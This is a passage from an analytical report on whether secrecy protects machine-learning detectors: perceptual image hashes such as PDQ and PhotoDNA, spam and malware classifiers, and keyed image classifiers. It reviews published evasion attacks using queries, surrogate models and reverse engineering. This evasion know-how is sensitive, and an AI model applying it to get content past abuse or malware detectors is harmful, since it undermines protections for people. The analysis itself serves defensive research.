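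The results also depend heavily on how Madden and colleagues define success. They required a change of 30 per cent because most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by more than that. But to evade a detector, an altered picture only has to differ from the original by more than the detector's threshold. Jain and colleagues regard PDQ thresholds of 30 and 70 as typical in practice. Madden and colleagues also report results for other definitions of success, shown here for whichever of their six attacks did best.

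| Share of bits that must change | PDQ | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (26 bits of PDQ) | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% (52 bits) | 10% | 77% | 100% |
| 30% (77 bits) | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| 40% (103 bits) | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The success rate against a service with a PDQ threshold of 30 would therefore be between 10 and 64 per cent, even with only 5,000 queries. The claim of robustness is reasonable for PDQ at a loose threshold, but not for PhotoDNA, which failed for 92 of 100 pictures under the strict definition.

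However, PhotoDNA's result may look worse than it should because Madden and colleagues counted changed bits, while detectors compare the sizes of the 144 numbers in its hash. A rise from 127 to 128 is tiny, but it changes all eight bits, from 01111111 to 10000000. The table is therefore weak evidence that the published hash is stronger than the secret one.

In another test, which required no access to any hash, Madden and colleagues applied four ordinary edits to 1,000 pictures, this time without limiting visible change. Compression and resizing never changed as many as 30 per cent of PDQ's bits, but one of the other two edits did so for 44 per cent of the pictures and the other for all of them. PDQ, like NeuralHash, has weaknesses under ordinary edits that keeping its design secret would not fix.

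### The cost of a looser threshold

A service could respond to evasion by loosening its threshold, so that evaders would have to alter a picture more. Jain and colleagues estimated how many more innocent pictures this would flag, using a reference list of 100,000 images and the 4.5 billion pictures sent on WhatsApp each day in 2017. They assumed that one picture in 10,000 was illegal, or 450,000 a day.

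| PDQ threshold | Innocent pictures flagged per day | Share of all pictures | Innocent pictures flagged for each illegal one sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 5 million | 0.1% | 11 |
| 70 bits | 7 million | 0.2% | 16 |
| 85 bits | 135 million | 3% | 300 |
| 90 bits | 1.6 billion | 36% | 3,600 |

Raising the matching threshold from 30 to 90 multiplies the false matches by 320, and the attack still succeeded every time at 90. At that threshold, the service would have flagged more than a third of all pictures, and the benefit would have been that altered pictures looked somewhat worse.

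The estimates for the two stricter thresholds are probably too high. Four of the five hashes gave the same figure of about 5 million at their strictest setting, although they work differently. Jain and colleagues assumed that no two pictures in their collection, ImageNet, looked alike. If it contains some near-duplicates, every hash would match them, and Jain and colleagues would have counted those correct matches as errors. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel removed thousands of duplicates from their collection of faces to avoid this. The large figures for 85 and 90 are harder to explain by near-duplicates, because they rise steeply as the threshold loosens.

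Longer reference lists make the dilemma worse. Jain and colleagues cite 47.2 million entries for NCMEC's database. If the error rate at a threshold of 85 stayed the same, an innocent picture would match 14 entries on average in a database that size, so a service would flag nearly every picture.

Replacing PDQ with a neural network does not remove the problem. In a 2022 follow-up, researchers at Imperial College London attacked a 256-bit hash based on the winning entry in a Facebook competition for recognising copied images. With access to the hash's output, they evaded detection for all 100 pictures at every threshold. At the strictest threshold, 1 per cent of images would falsely match a list of a million, which on WhatsApp would be about 45 million pictures a day.

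Jain and colleagues also considered Apple's approach of waiting for several matches before flagging an account. They compared innocent users with offenders who sent the same number of pictures, a tenth of which were illegal and had been altered to evade the hash. The two groups were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, because an altered illegal picture was about as likely as an innocent one to match something on the list. Adding altered copies to the list would not help much, since the program could produce many versions of one picture whose hashes differed widely.

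### What a hidden design adds

Comparing PDQ's success rates with PhotoDNA's cannot show the effect of secrecy, because the two hashes differ in much more than whether their designs are public. Comparing attackers who know different amounts about the same function is more informative. Jain and colleagues did this for the cosine transform in pHash, the older public hash that inspired PDQ. They left out the final rounding to bits, which let them calculate the smallest change that could evade the detector.

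Write the change to the picture as a list of numbers $\delta$, and the transform as a matrix $A$ that turns it into a change in the hash, $A\delta$. The rows of $A$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so the transform can never make a change longer:

$$\lVert A\delta \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert$$

To move the hash by a threshold distance $T$, an attacker must change the picture by at least $T$. An attacker who knows the design can look for changes of exactly that size, while one who sees only the outputs has to find them by experiment.

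Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,000 pictures. The attacker with output access succeeded every time, and 96 per cent of the changes were at most twice the theoretical minimum. Two methods that used the design succeeded for 98.7 and 66.3 per cent of the pictures. They failed for the rest because they could not find a minimum-size change that kept every pixel within the range from black to white. In this test, the evader did not need to know the design, though knowing it would have allowed a less visible change, usually by a factor of two at most. The 2026 attacks on PhotoDNA, which used its full design, show that such knowledge can also save hours of computing and make forged matches exact.

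A company could replace PDQ's 256 waves with a secret selection, which would work somewhat like a key. Jain and colleagues did not test this but thought it unlikely to stop their attack, because an attacker who can run the function can observe the effect of the selection without knowing which waves were chosen. The hash would also recognise ordinary copies less well, since PDQ already uses the waves that carry the most important features.

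Madden and colleagues suggest flipping some of the hash's bits at random each time, to confuse an attacker trying to learn from small changes. Flipping 10 per cent of the bits reduced the success rate of evasion against PhotoDNA from 92 per cent to 27 per cent. But for PDQ, 10 per cent is about 26 bits. If only the new picture's hash were randomised, even an exact copy would differ from its reference by about 26 bits, which is most of a threshold of 30. An evader could also practise on the published version of PDQ, which has no random flips.

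### Keeping the function on a server

Running the hash function on a server hides its outputs as well as its design. Prokos and colleagues note that Microsoft's terms for its PhotoDNA cloud service restrict access even to scan results.

Experiments by Prokos and colleagues give some idea of what an attacker could do without the hashes. The researchers altered pictures to evade PhotoDNA, using a program that learned only whether each version still matched the original. This took less than an hour and, by Madden and colleagues' estimate, about 30,000 queries. But Prokos and colleagues ran the leaked function on their own computer. On a company's server, each query would be an upload that the company might report.

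An attacker might instead build a surrogate model that imitates the hidden function, and practise on that. Prokos and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then forged matches against the imitations, but none of the 30 forgeries worked on the real hashes. They tried only one type of network, so a better imitation might succeed. However, their networks learned from the real functions' outputs, which a server would not provide.

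Publishing PDQ removed this protection, much as the leak of PhotoDNA's code did for PhotoDNA. Keeping the threshold secret would do little to help, because the attack worked even at thresholds too loose for any large service to use.

Davis and Rosen, however, described PDQ as part of a suite of tools and said that Facebook hashed terrorist propaganda in several ways, much as Farid recommends, so getting past PDQ may not be enough to avoid detection. A company can publish one hash to exchange fingerprints with partners and run another, which it has never distributed, on its own servers.

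## Malware and email filters: attacking a classifier without seeing it

Malware and spam filters have to catch items that nobody has reported before, so a list of known fingerprints is not enough. Many use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes such as malicious and harmless. It classifies each item by its features, measurable properties such as the words in an email or the size of a file. The owner can hide the features, the training examples, the type of classifier and its parameters.

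An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can still send it test items and learn from the answers. The attacker can also practise on a surrogate model, which can work because models that learn the same task from similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. Prokos and colleagues' imitations of PhotoDNA and PDQ produced no working forgeries, but evasion is easier than forgery because an evader only has to move an item out of the class that the filter blocks, whereas a forger has to produce one particular hash.

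### Learning from yes-or-no answers

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs when they can see only whether the filter blocks or accepts each message. The attacker knows which features the filter uses and starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. They try to get the blocked message accepted with as few changes as possible, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

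They concentrated on linear classifiers, which were popular in spam filters. A linear classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and blocks the item if the total exceeds a threshold $T$:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > T$$

Suppose that each feature can take any numerical value. The attacker turns the blocked item into the accepted one by changing one feature at a time, and needs at most $n$ queries to find a change that flips the verdict. The items just before and after that change differ in a single feature and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Testing the midpoint between them shows which half of the interval contains the boundary, and 20 such tests narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original width. From a point close to the boundary, the attacker can estimate the other weights in the same way, by finding how far each feature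 has to move before the verdict changes.

The number of queries therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. At 20 queries per feature, a filter with 1,000 features would take about 20,000 queries to learn. Its weights may contain far more information than a 128-bit key, but the attacker can learn them one at a time. A wrong guess at the key of a sound cipher doesn't reveal whether any of its bits were right. If it did, an attacker could recover a 128-bit key in about 128 guesses.

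Words are harder because a word is either in an email or not, so there is no midpoint to test. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The attacker doesn't need this information, however. Lowd and Meek's method for words starts from the accepted message and makes it more like the spam, keeping only the changes that the filter still accepts. If every word change is equally undesirable to the attacker, the final message requires at most twice the minimum number of changes to the spam, and the number of queries stays manageable.

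This does not hold for every classifier. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts only two items. The attacker already has one and can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search, as with a cryptographic key. But a filter that strict would block almost all legitimate mail.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had labelled by hand. One filter learned its weights with naive Bayes and the other with maximum entropy. The simulated attacker chose words from either a dictionary of 23,000 English words or a list of 1,000, and Lowd and Meek ran each combination 1,000 times.

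| Filter and word list | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 words | 261,000 | 6.5 million | 23 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
| Maximum entropy, 23,000 words | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |

261,000 queries take three days at one test message a second. Using the shorter list cuts the number of queries by about 90 per cent, and the spammer has to change only a few more words. The table leaves out failed runs. In 16 per cent of the naive Bayes runs and 28 per cent of the others, the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually solve this by starting from a different pair of messages. They had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected a spammer who knew the field to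 need far fewer queries.

### PDFrate and four levels of knowledge

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov measured how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. They attacked PDFrate, an online service that looked for malicious PDF files. PDFrate used 202 features, including a file's size and number of fonts. A thousand decision trees each classified the file, and the service reported the percentage that classified it as malicious.

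The researchers knew 135 of PDFrate's features from a technical report and could alter 68 of them. They did this by adding content that PDF readers ignore, and a separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. Their attacker always knew these features, but only sometimes had PDFrate's training examples or knew its classifier type. Without the training examples, the attacker used a substitute collection of the same size, in which the malicious files were newer.

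They tried two attacks. In the first, called mimicry, they gave a malicious file the features of a harmless one. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that did best against their own classifier. In the second, they trained a different type of classifier as a surrogate and changed the malicious file to lower the surrogate's score. They ran both attacks on their own computers and submitted only the finished files to PDFrate. The table gives five of the six combinations they tested, each on the same 100 malicious files.

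| What the attacker knew | Attack | Median PDFrate score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | Almost 100% |
| Features | Mimicry | 42% |
| Features | Surrogate | About 33% |
| Features and type of classifier | Mimicry | 37% |
| Features and training examples | Surrogate | 29% |
| Features, training examples and type of classifier | Mimicry | 28% |

PDFrate's designers had not set a threshold. If the service had blocked files scoring above 50 per cent, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have got through in every combination except mimicry with knowledge of the features alone. Lowering the threshold to catch the best-informed attacker's files would have raised the false alarm rate to about 7 per cent.

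The attacker who knew only the features caused most of the drop in score. For mimicry, knowing the type of classifier lowered the median score by another 5 points, and also having the training examples lowered it by 9 more. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features matters most, followed by the training data. For features chosen by hand, they see "no other way than to hide" the most important knowledge about them.

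Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that hiding the training examples and the type of classifier gives little protection once an attacker knows the features, but not how well hiding the features would work, because the attacker knew most of them in every test. Šrndić and Laskov did not test attackers without that knowledge because they knew of no technique for such a case. Keeping 67 of its 202 features secret did not protect PDFrate.

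Hiding the training examples did make it harder for the attacker to predict whether an attack would work. When the researchers built a local copy using PDFrate's type of classifier but different training examples, the copy gave their altered files a median score of 18 per cent, while PDFrate gave them 37 per cent. When they used PDFrate's own training examples, the median was 29 per cent on the copy and 28 per cent on PDFrate. An attacker with those examples could therefore test files on a local copy and submit only the ones likely to pass.

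PDFrate's designers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data, a defence that did not depend on secrecy. Šrndić and Laskov found that it worked well if the designers had anticipated the exact attack, but that the detector caught fewer than 10 per cent of the altered files if the designers had prepared for a different one.

### Cylance's antivirus model

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, bypassed CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to recognise malicious programs. Cylance had not published the model, but the product ran on customers' computers, so the researchers could take it apart. They found that the model was strongly biased towards a popular video game, so adding text from the game to a malicious program could make the model classify the program as harmless. SC Media reported that Cylance's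 programmers had approved some of the game's files, perhaps because the model had been flagging them by mistake.

Adi Ashkenazy, one of the researchers, told the trade publication SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up had taken about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). The bypass worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a sample of 384. In Cylance's own tests it worked 50 per cent of the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about software flaws.

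BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components. It made the software detect tampering with features, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the result, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers received the fix automatically from 21 July, three days after the researchers went public. A TETRA operator would need far longer to replace its radios. So would a company switching from PhotoDNA to a new hash, because it relies on a shared list of fingerprints, which a malware classifier does not need.

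The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the specific attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave attackers enough freedom to try again, and it advised customers to use other kinds of detection as well.

Secrecy may have protected CrowdStrike, one of Cylance's competitors. Ashkenazy said that he and his colleague had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was technically harder to obtain than Cylance's, which was easy to download. Restricting who could get the software seems to have been more useful than hiding the model inside it. Even that protection may be weakening, since Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, argues that language models are making security products easier to reverse-engineer.

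### Proofpoint's email scores

Proofpoint also kept its spam classifier hidden, but its software wrote scores into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Researchers used the collected scores to train a copy of the classifier. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they learned from the copy to get emails past the live system, and presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

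An attacker could see the scores without an account at one of Proofpoint's customers. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if someone wrote to a non-existent address, another mail server might return the message with the scores still in its headers. Proofpoint advised its customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached such a server. It called removing the scores from the headers optional, though it said this would not make the product less effective.

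Proofpoint rated the problem 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. It said the copied score was only an intermediate result, its spam rules were updated every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that calculated scores separately for each recipient. These are good reasons to expect a copy to become less accurate, but Proofpoint did not publish a test of how quickly this happened. AVID gives no success rate for the attack either, so the incident shows that an attacker can turn leaked scores into a useful surrogate, but not how reliable that surrogate was.

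### Does it help to hide whether a classifier has a defence?

The best surrogate for an attack depends on the classifier it has to imitate. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested this on a much larger scale than the PDFrate study, but with image classifiers instead of malware detectors. They asked how much an owner gains by hiding whether the classifier has a defence against deliberately altered images.

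The researchers collected 190 models and excluded nine that did not work with all of their attacks. Of the remaining 181, they used 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. Some of the models were defended, for example by special training. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack made changes too small for a person to notice, and the attacker never queried the target. The table gives the average share of pictures that the targets misclassified.

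| Target | No attack | Attack from an undefended surrogate | Attack from a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, the attacker did better when the surrogate matched the target, though a few attacks, most of them weak, were exceptions. The strength of the surrogate's defence made little difference. Earlier tests had used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended classifiers look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points to a defended classifier's error rate, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.2.

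Since the attacker wants to match the defender and the defender wants to avoid being matched, Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice as a game. For one of the attacks on ImageNet, the error rates were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner announces its choice, it should announce a defended classifier. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. If the owner keeps its choice secret, it can use an undefended classifier with some probability $q$. The best $q$ makes both surrogates equally useful to the attacker:

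$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.215$, which gives an error rate of 36.07 per cent. Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or 34 pictures in every 10,000.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both collections. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. In the other seven, one side had the same best choice whatever the other did, so its opponent could predict that choice and secrecy made no difference. A real attacker would also choose the best of the nine attacks. When the researchers allowed this, secrecy helped by 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

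They conclude that transparency can do non-trivial damage to security, and that even revealing whether a defence exists helps the attacker. But the benefit of hiding this is only 18 pictures in 10,000, small enough that another selection of models might remove it. The defence itself has a much larger effect, lowering the error rate in the table above by almost 22 points against an attacker who matches the owner's choice.

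The benefit also comes from choosing at random, and keeping a predictable choice secret would gain nothing. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the owner's probabilities and lacks only the result of the draw. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this kind of secret, which works like a tiny key of about 0.75 bits at $q = 0.215$.

Random choice can also improve accuracy on unaltered pictures, a benefit the game does not include. Undefended ImageNet models classified 75.8 per cent of these pictures correctly, compared with 71.7 per cent for defended ones. When the attacker can choose any of the nine attacks, the owner's best policy is to use an undefended model 11.7 per cent of the time. On those averages, this would improve accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the gain in security.

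Secrecy would protect a classifier much more against attackers who guess badly. If they always assumed that the target was undefended, as earlier researchers had, a defended classifier's error rate would be 12.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points lower on ImageNet than against attackers who chose their surrogate well. Secrecy helps little against attackers who have worked out that a sensible owner will probably use a defence.

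### Limiting queries

The owner of a hidden classifier can also limit the number of queries. Fenaux and colleagues say that such limits can largely counter attacks that depend on many queries, though they did not test this. If a filter allowed each account 100 test messages a day, then by Lowd and Meek's figures the median attack on the naive Bayes filter with common words would take 250 days from one account, but only one day from 250 accounts. A limit therefore works best if accounts are expensive or if the owner can recognise that several belong to the same person.

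Query limits do nothing against an attacker who has a copy of the software, as Skylight's researchers did. They also do little against an attacker who trains a surrogate on other data, because that attacker may need to submit only the finished item. Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate this way.

### Giving away less in each answer

Owners can also make each answer less informative. With 1,000 trees voting, PDFrate could return 1,001 different scores, which is at most ten bits of information per query, compared with at most one for a plain verdict. Šrndić and Laskov criticised PDFrate for revealing more than it needed to, but their own attacks did not use the scores until the end, so hiding them would not have stopped those attacks. Hiding the scores would have helped Proofpoint more, because without the scores in the headers the researchers would have had no numbers to copy.

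Even an email filter's verdicts are hard to hide, since a spammer can open an account with the same provider and see which messages arrive. Some spammers instead tracked messages sent to ordinary recipients, using a tiny image hosted on their own server and different for each version of the message. When a recipient opened the email, the mail program fetched the image, which showed the spammer that this version had arrived. The news site 150sec reports that such feedback reduced the number of words a spammer had to add from hundreds to fewer than 30, although it does not name the experiment behind these figures. Mail programs can prevent this tracking by not loading images automatically.

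Delaying the answer should slow an attacker too, because in a search like Lowd and Meek's each query depends on the last result. If a filter took a day to reveal its verdict, 20 halvings of an interval would take 20 days. But the attacker could search along many features at once, so the whole attack would take less than a day per query. Lowd and Meek did not test delays. Delays are also hard to combine with prompt protection, since blocking a malicious file immediately reveals the filter's verdict.

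### Retraining

Retraining a detector may make an attacker's knowledge of it outdated. Lowd and Meek left open whether the knowledge needed to defeat a spam filter today would still be useful tomorrow. Šrndić and Laskov chose a detector that was not retrained regularly, partly because each update would have made their earlier results obsolete. Proofpoint and BlackBerry both cited frequent updates in their defence, and BlackBerry said Cylance was already on its sixth generation of models.

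The PDFrate experiment suggests that retraining on new examples alone may not be enough. An attack built using a surrogate with different training files and a different type of classifier still reduced the median score to about 33 per cent. An attack that works despite such large differences may also work after an update that keeps the features and replaces some of the examples.

A classifier's parameters make a poor substitute for a key because a retrained classifier is likely to keep some of its old weaknesses, whereas a new random key is independent of the old one. An owner could instead use a key to randomise the classifier, or give different users different classifiers. Proofpoint's newer engine does something similar by scoring mail separately for each recipient. A spammer who studies the scores in one mailbox learns less about the others, but someone attacking a single person could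 still study the scores for that person's mail.

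## Image classifiers with a secret key

Since 2018, several research groups have tried to give classifiers a proper secret key, because a classifier's parameters make a poor one. In their schemes, a random secret determines how the system scrambles each picture before classifying it, and everything else can be public. Most groups tested their schemes on pictures of everyday things such as cats and ships, because suitable pictures are freely available. An attack in these tests is a small change to a picture that makes the classifier choose the wrong class, just as an evader tries to make a detector choose the wrong class.

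### Shuffling every pixel

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) explicitly bases its design on Kerckhoffs's principle. The key selects an order for the pixels. The owner shuffles all the training pictures into this order, trains an ordinary neural network on them, and shuffles every new picture the same way before classifying it. A person would see only noise in the shuffled pictures, but the network can still learn from them because each pixel always moves to the same place. A picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 784! possible orders, or about $3 \times 10^{1930}$.

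The attacker in this scheme knows the network's structure, the shuffling method and the training pictures, and can see which class the system assigns to any picture. The attacker does not know the key and cannot see the shuffled pictures, which would make the key easy to work out. Taran and colleagues wanted every classifier to have its own key, so that each self-driving car, for example, would recognise road signs slightly differently.

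They tested the scheme on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits and 1,000 small pictures of clothing. The table gives the share that the classifiers got wrong.

| Pictures and attack | Ordinary classifier, no attack | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Keyed classifier, no attack | Keyed classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, strong attack (three versions) | 1% | 100% | 3% | 9–15% |
| Digits, fast attack | 1% | 92% | 1.4% | 18% |
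| Clothing, strong attack (three versions) | 7.5% | 100% | 11.5% | 12–13% |
| Clothing, fast attack | 8.6% | 61% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

The key lowered accuracy by a few points at most and stopped most of the attacks. But the researchers seem to have prepared the altered pictures on an ordinary network and then shown them to the keyed one, so the simulated attacker took no account of the defence. The strong attack makes the smallest change that fools the network it is designed on, which leaves little margin for fooling a different one. That may be why the cruder, faster attack was more effective against the keyed classifier. Taran and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could see the classifier's answers, but left attacks that learn from those answers to future work.

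### Scrambling small blocks

Shuffling a whole picture separates pixels that were neighbours, and a network needs to know about neighbours to recognise anything complicated. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found that Taran and colleagues' method classified only 65 per cent of CIFAR-10's tiny colour pictures correctly, and 10 per cent of ImageNet's photographs. They therefore divided each picture into blocks, usually of 4 × 4 pixels, and left the blocks in place. With three colour values for each pixel, a block contains 48 numbers. AprilPyone and Kiya tried three ways of scrambling them, and in each case treated every block alike:

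- Pixel shuffling puts the 48 numbers into a secret order.
- Bit flipping inverts a secret half of them, as in a photographic negative.
- The encryption version replaces a secret half of them with other numbers from a table.

As before, the owner trains the network on scrambled pictures and scrambles each new picture with the same key. AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that an attacker knew the whole method and might have stolen the network's parameters, but had to guess the key. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, the same amount the landscape was darkened in the toy example. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly.

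| Classifier | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.45% | About 0% | 73.70% | About 0% |
| Keyed, encryption version | 92.30% | 91.48% | 72.18% | 71.43% |
| Trained on attacked pictures, no key | 83.80% | 46.44% | Not given | Not given |

These were remarkable figures, since the attack reduced the keyed classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. AprilPyone and Kiya also tried to find the keys. Pixel shuffling has 48!, or about $10^{61}$, possible keys, which is equivalent to 203 bits. The other two versions only select 24 numbers out of 48, which gives

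$$\binom{48}{24} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{13}$$

keys, or about 45 bits. That is fewer than the 56 bits of DES, although testing a key takes longer here because it means running a neural network.

With the network's parameters, the researchers could search for a key without trying every one. They started from a random key, changed it a little at a time and kept the changes that made the network more accurate. Attacks using the resulting keys succeeded 78 per cent of the time against bit flipping but less than 4 per cent of the time against the other two versions. The encryption version has exactly as many keys as bit flipping, so the number of keys cannot explain the difference. With bit flipping, a partly correct key evidently works partly, so an attacker can improve a guess step by step, which a sound cipher would not allow.

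### Why researchers test against informed attackers

Most attack programs rely on the gradient, a calculation that shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would push the network towards a wrong answer. Before 2018, many designers added a step to their classifiers that happened to spoil this calculation. Standard attack programs failed against these classifiers, and the designers took this as evidence of security.

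In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences, seven of which relied on spoiling the gradients an attacker would use. They adapted their attacks to each design, fully defeating six of the seven and partly defeating the other. Some defences, for instance, cleaned up a picture before classifying it. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* that an attacker could calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step were not there, because a cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original.

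The pictures that fooled these classifiers still existed, and the defences only made them harder to find with one kind of program. Someone who knows the design can write a different program that finds them and share it with everyone else. A test with an uninformed attacker therefore can't separate a defence's strength from the attacker's ignorance of it, which may not last. In evaluations up to 2026, defences have continued to look much stronger against attackers who ignore them than against attackers who plan for them.

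Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a keyed classifier may keep only its key secret. AprilPyone and Kiya thought their key met Carlini and colleagues' two conditions for a secret, because the owner could replace it by retraining the network and an attacker could not extract it. But these conditions apply only to the key, and an attacker may be able to fool the classifier without it.

### Three attacks that did not need the key

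AprilPyone and Kiya discovered this themselves within weeks. In their October paper, the simulated attackers who learned from the classifier's output sent it pictures scrambled with their own, wrong key. A real online service would accept an ordinary picture and scramble it with the right key before classifying it. In November, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tested pixel shuffling under these more realistic conditions in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Both papers use two of the same attack programs, which makes the effect of the change easy to see.

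| Attack program | Success with the wrong key (October) | Success when the service applies the right key (November) | Success against an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| B | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

A third program, limited to 2,000 queries per picture, succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time. All three did equally well against Taran and colleagues' original scheme. Attackers who could see the classifier's outputs did about as well against a keyed classifier as against an undefended one.

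Modern ciphers are expected to withstand this kind of access. Cryptographers routinely assume that an attacker can have messages of their choice encrypted, and the results should still look random to anyone without the key. A classifier's answers cannot look random, because it has to label a picture of a ship as a ship, even when the picture changes slightly. An attacker can therefore change a picture gradually and track when the answer switches from one class to another, however the classifier transforms the pixels before answering.

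Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind found another way round pixel shuffling. Their attacker had the network's parameters and training pictures but neither the key nor any of the system's answers. AprilPyone and Kiya had expected their scheme to withstand an attacker with this knowledge. Rusu's team trained a substitute for the secret scrambling step so that the stolen network classified ordinary pictures correctly, then designed their attacks against the substitute and network together. The substitute did not have to resemble the real scrambling. On CIFAR-10, the attacks lowered the keyed classifier's accuracy from 96.98 per cent to zero.

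The third attack used a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker trains with a guessed key and then uses to design the altered pictures. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) simulated this attack in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, and it reduced the 2020 scheme's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.69 to 10.06 per cent. AprilPyone (the same researcher as MaungMaung) and Kiya had tried a similar attack on CIFAR-10 in 2020, and it succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, but the two tests used different pictures, networks and attack programs.

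| What the attacker had, besides the design | Pictures | Result against pixel shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| The system's output | CIFAR-10 | 98.9–99.9% of attacks succeeded |
| The parameters and the training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 96.98% to 0% |
| The training pictures and a guessed key | ImageNet | Accuracy fell from 75.69% to 10.06% |

### Stronger keyed classifiers

Researchers have responded by using several keys at once. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) had already proposed combining the scores of several channels, each with its own keyed transformation. In their November paper, AprilPyone and Kiya let nine networks with different keys vote on the class, which cut the success rates of the three attack programs to between 1 and 9 per cent. But the attacker saw scores from only one network,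 while all nine decided the result. Part of the protection therefore came from misleading feedback, and AprilPyone and Kiya did not report a test in which the attacker used the result of the vote instead.

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) reports that a simple group of four keyed networks classified about 80 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly without an attack, but only 7 per cent under a standard set of attacks. A group in which the participating networks varied at random classified 66 per cent correctly under the same attacks. On CIFAR-10, *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports 1.5 per cent under attack for the simple group and 76 per cent for the random one. Both groups had secret keys, so the improvement came from unpredictable answers. An attacker may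 be able to undo some of it by repeating each query and averaging the answers.

Rusu and colleagues used a more complicated transformation. They fitted a small neural network to each picture, always starting from the same secret 64-bit number, and classified the picture from the small network's internal values. The fitting took as much computing as the classification itself. The classifier was right on 93 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 82 per cent when the attacker developed the attack on an ordinary network, and to 35 per cent when the researchers used their substitute for the secret step. They were careful not to claim that the classifier was robust.

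Across 100,000 wrong keys, the classifier still got about 30 per cent of the pictures right on average, and 57 per cent with the best wrong key. Guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent. Pictures scrambled with different keys still had enough in common for the classifier to recognise some of them, whereas decrypting a message with the wrong key should reveal nothing about it.

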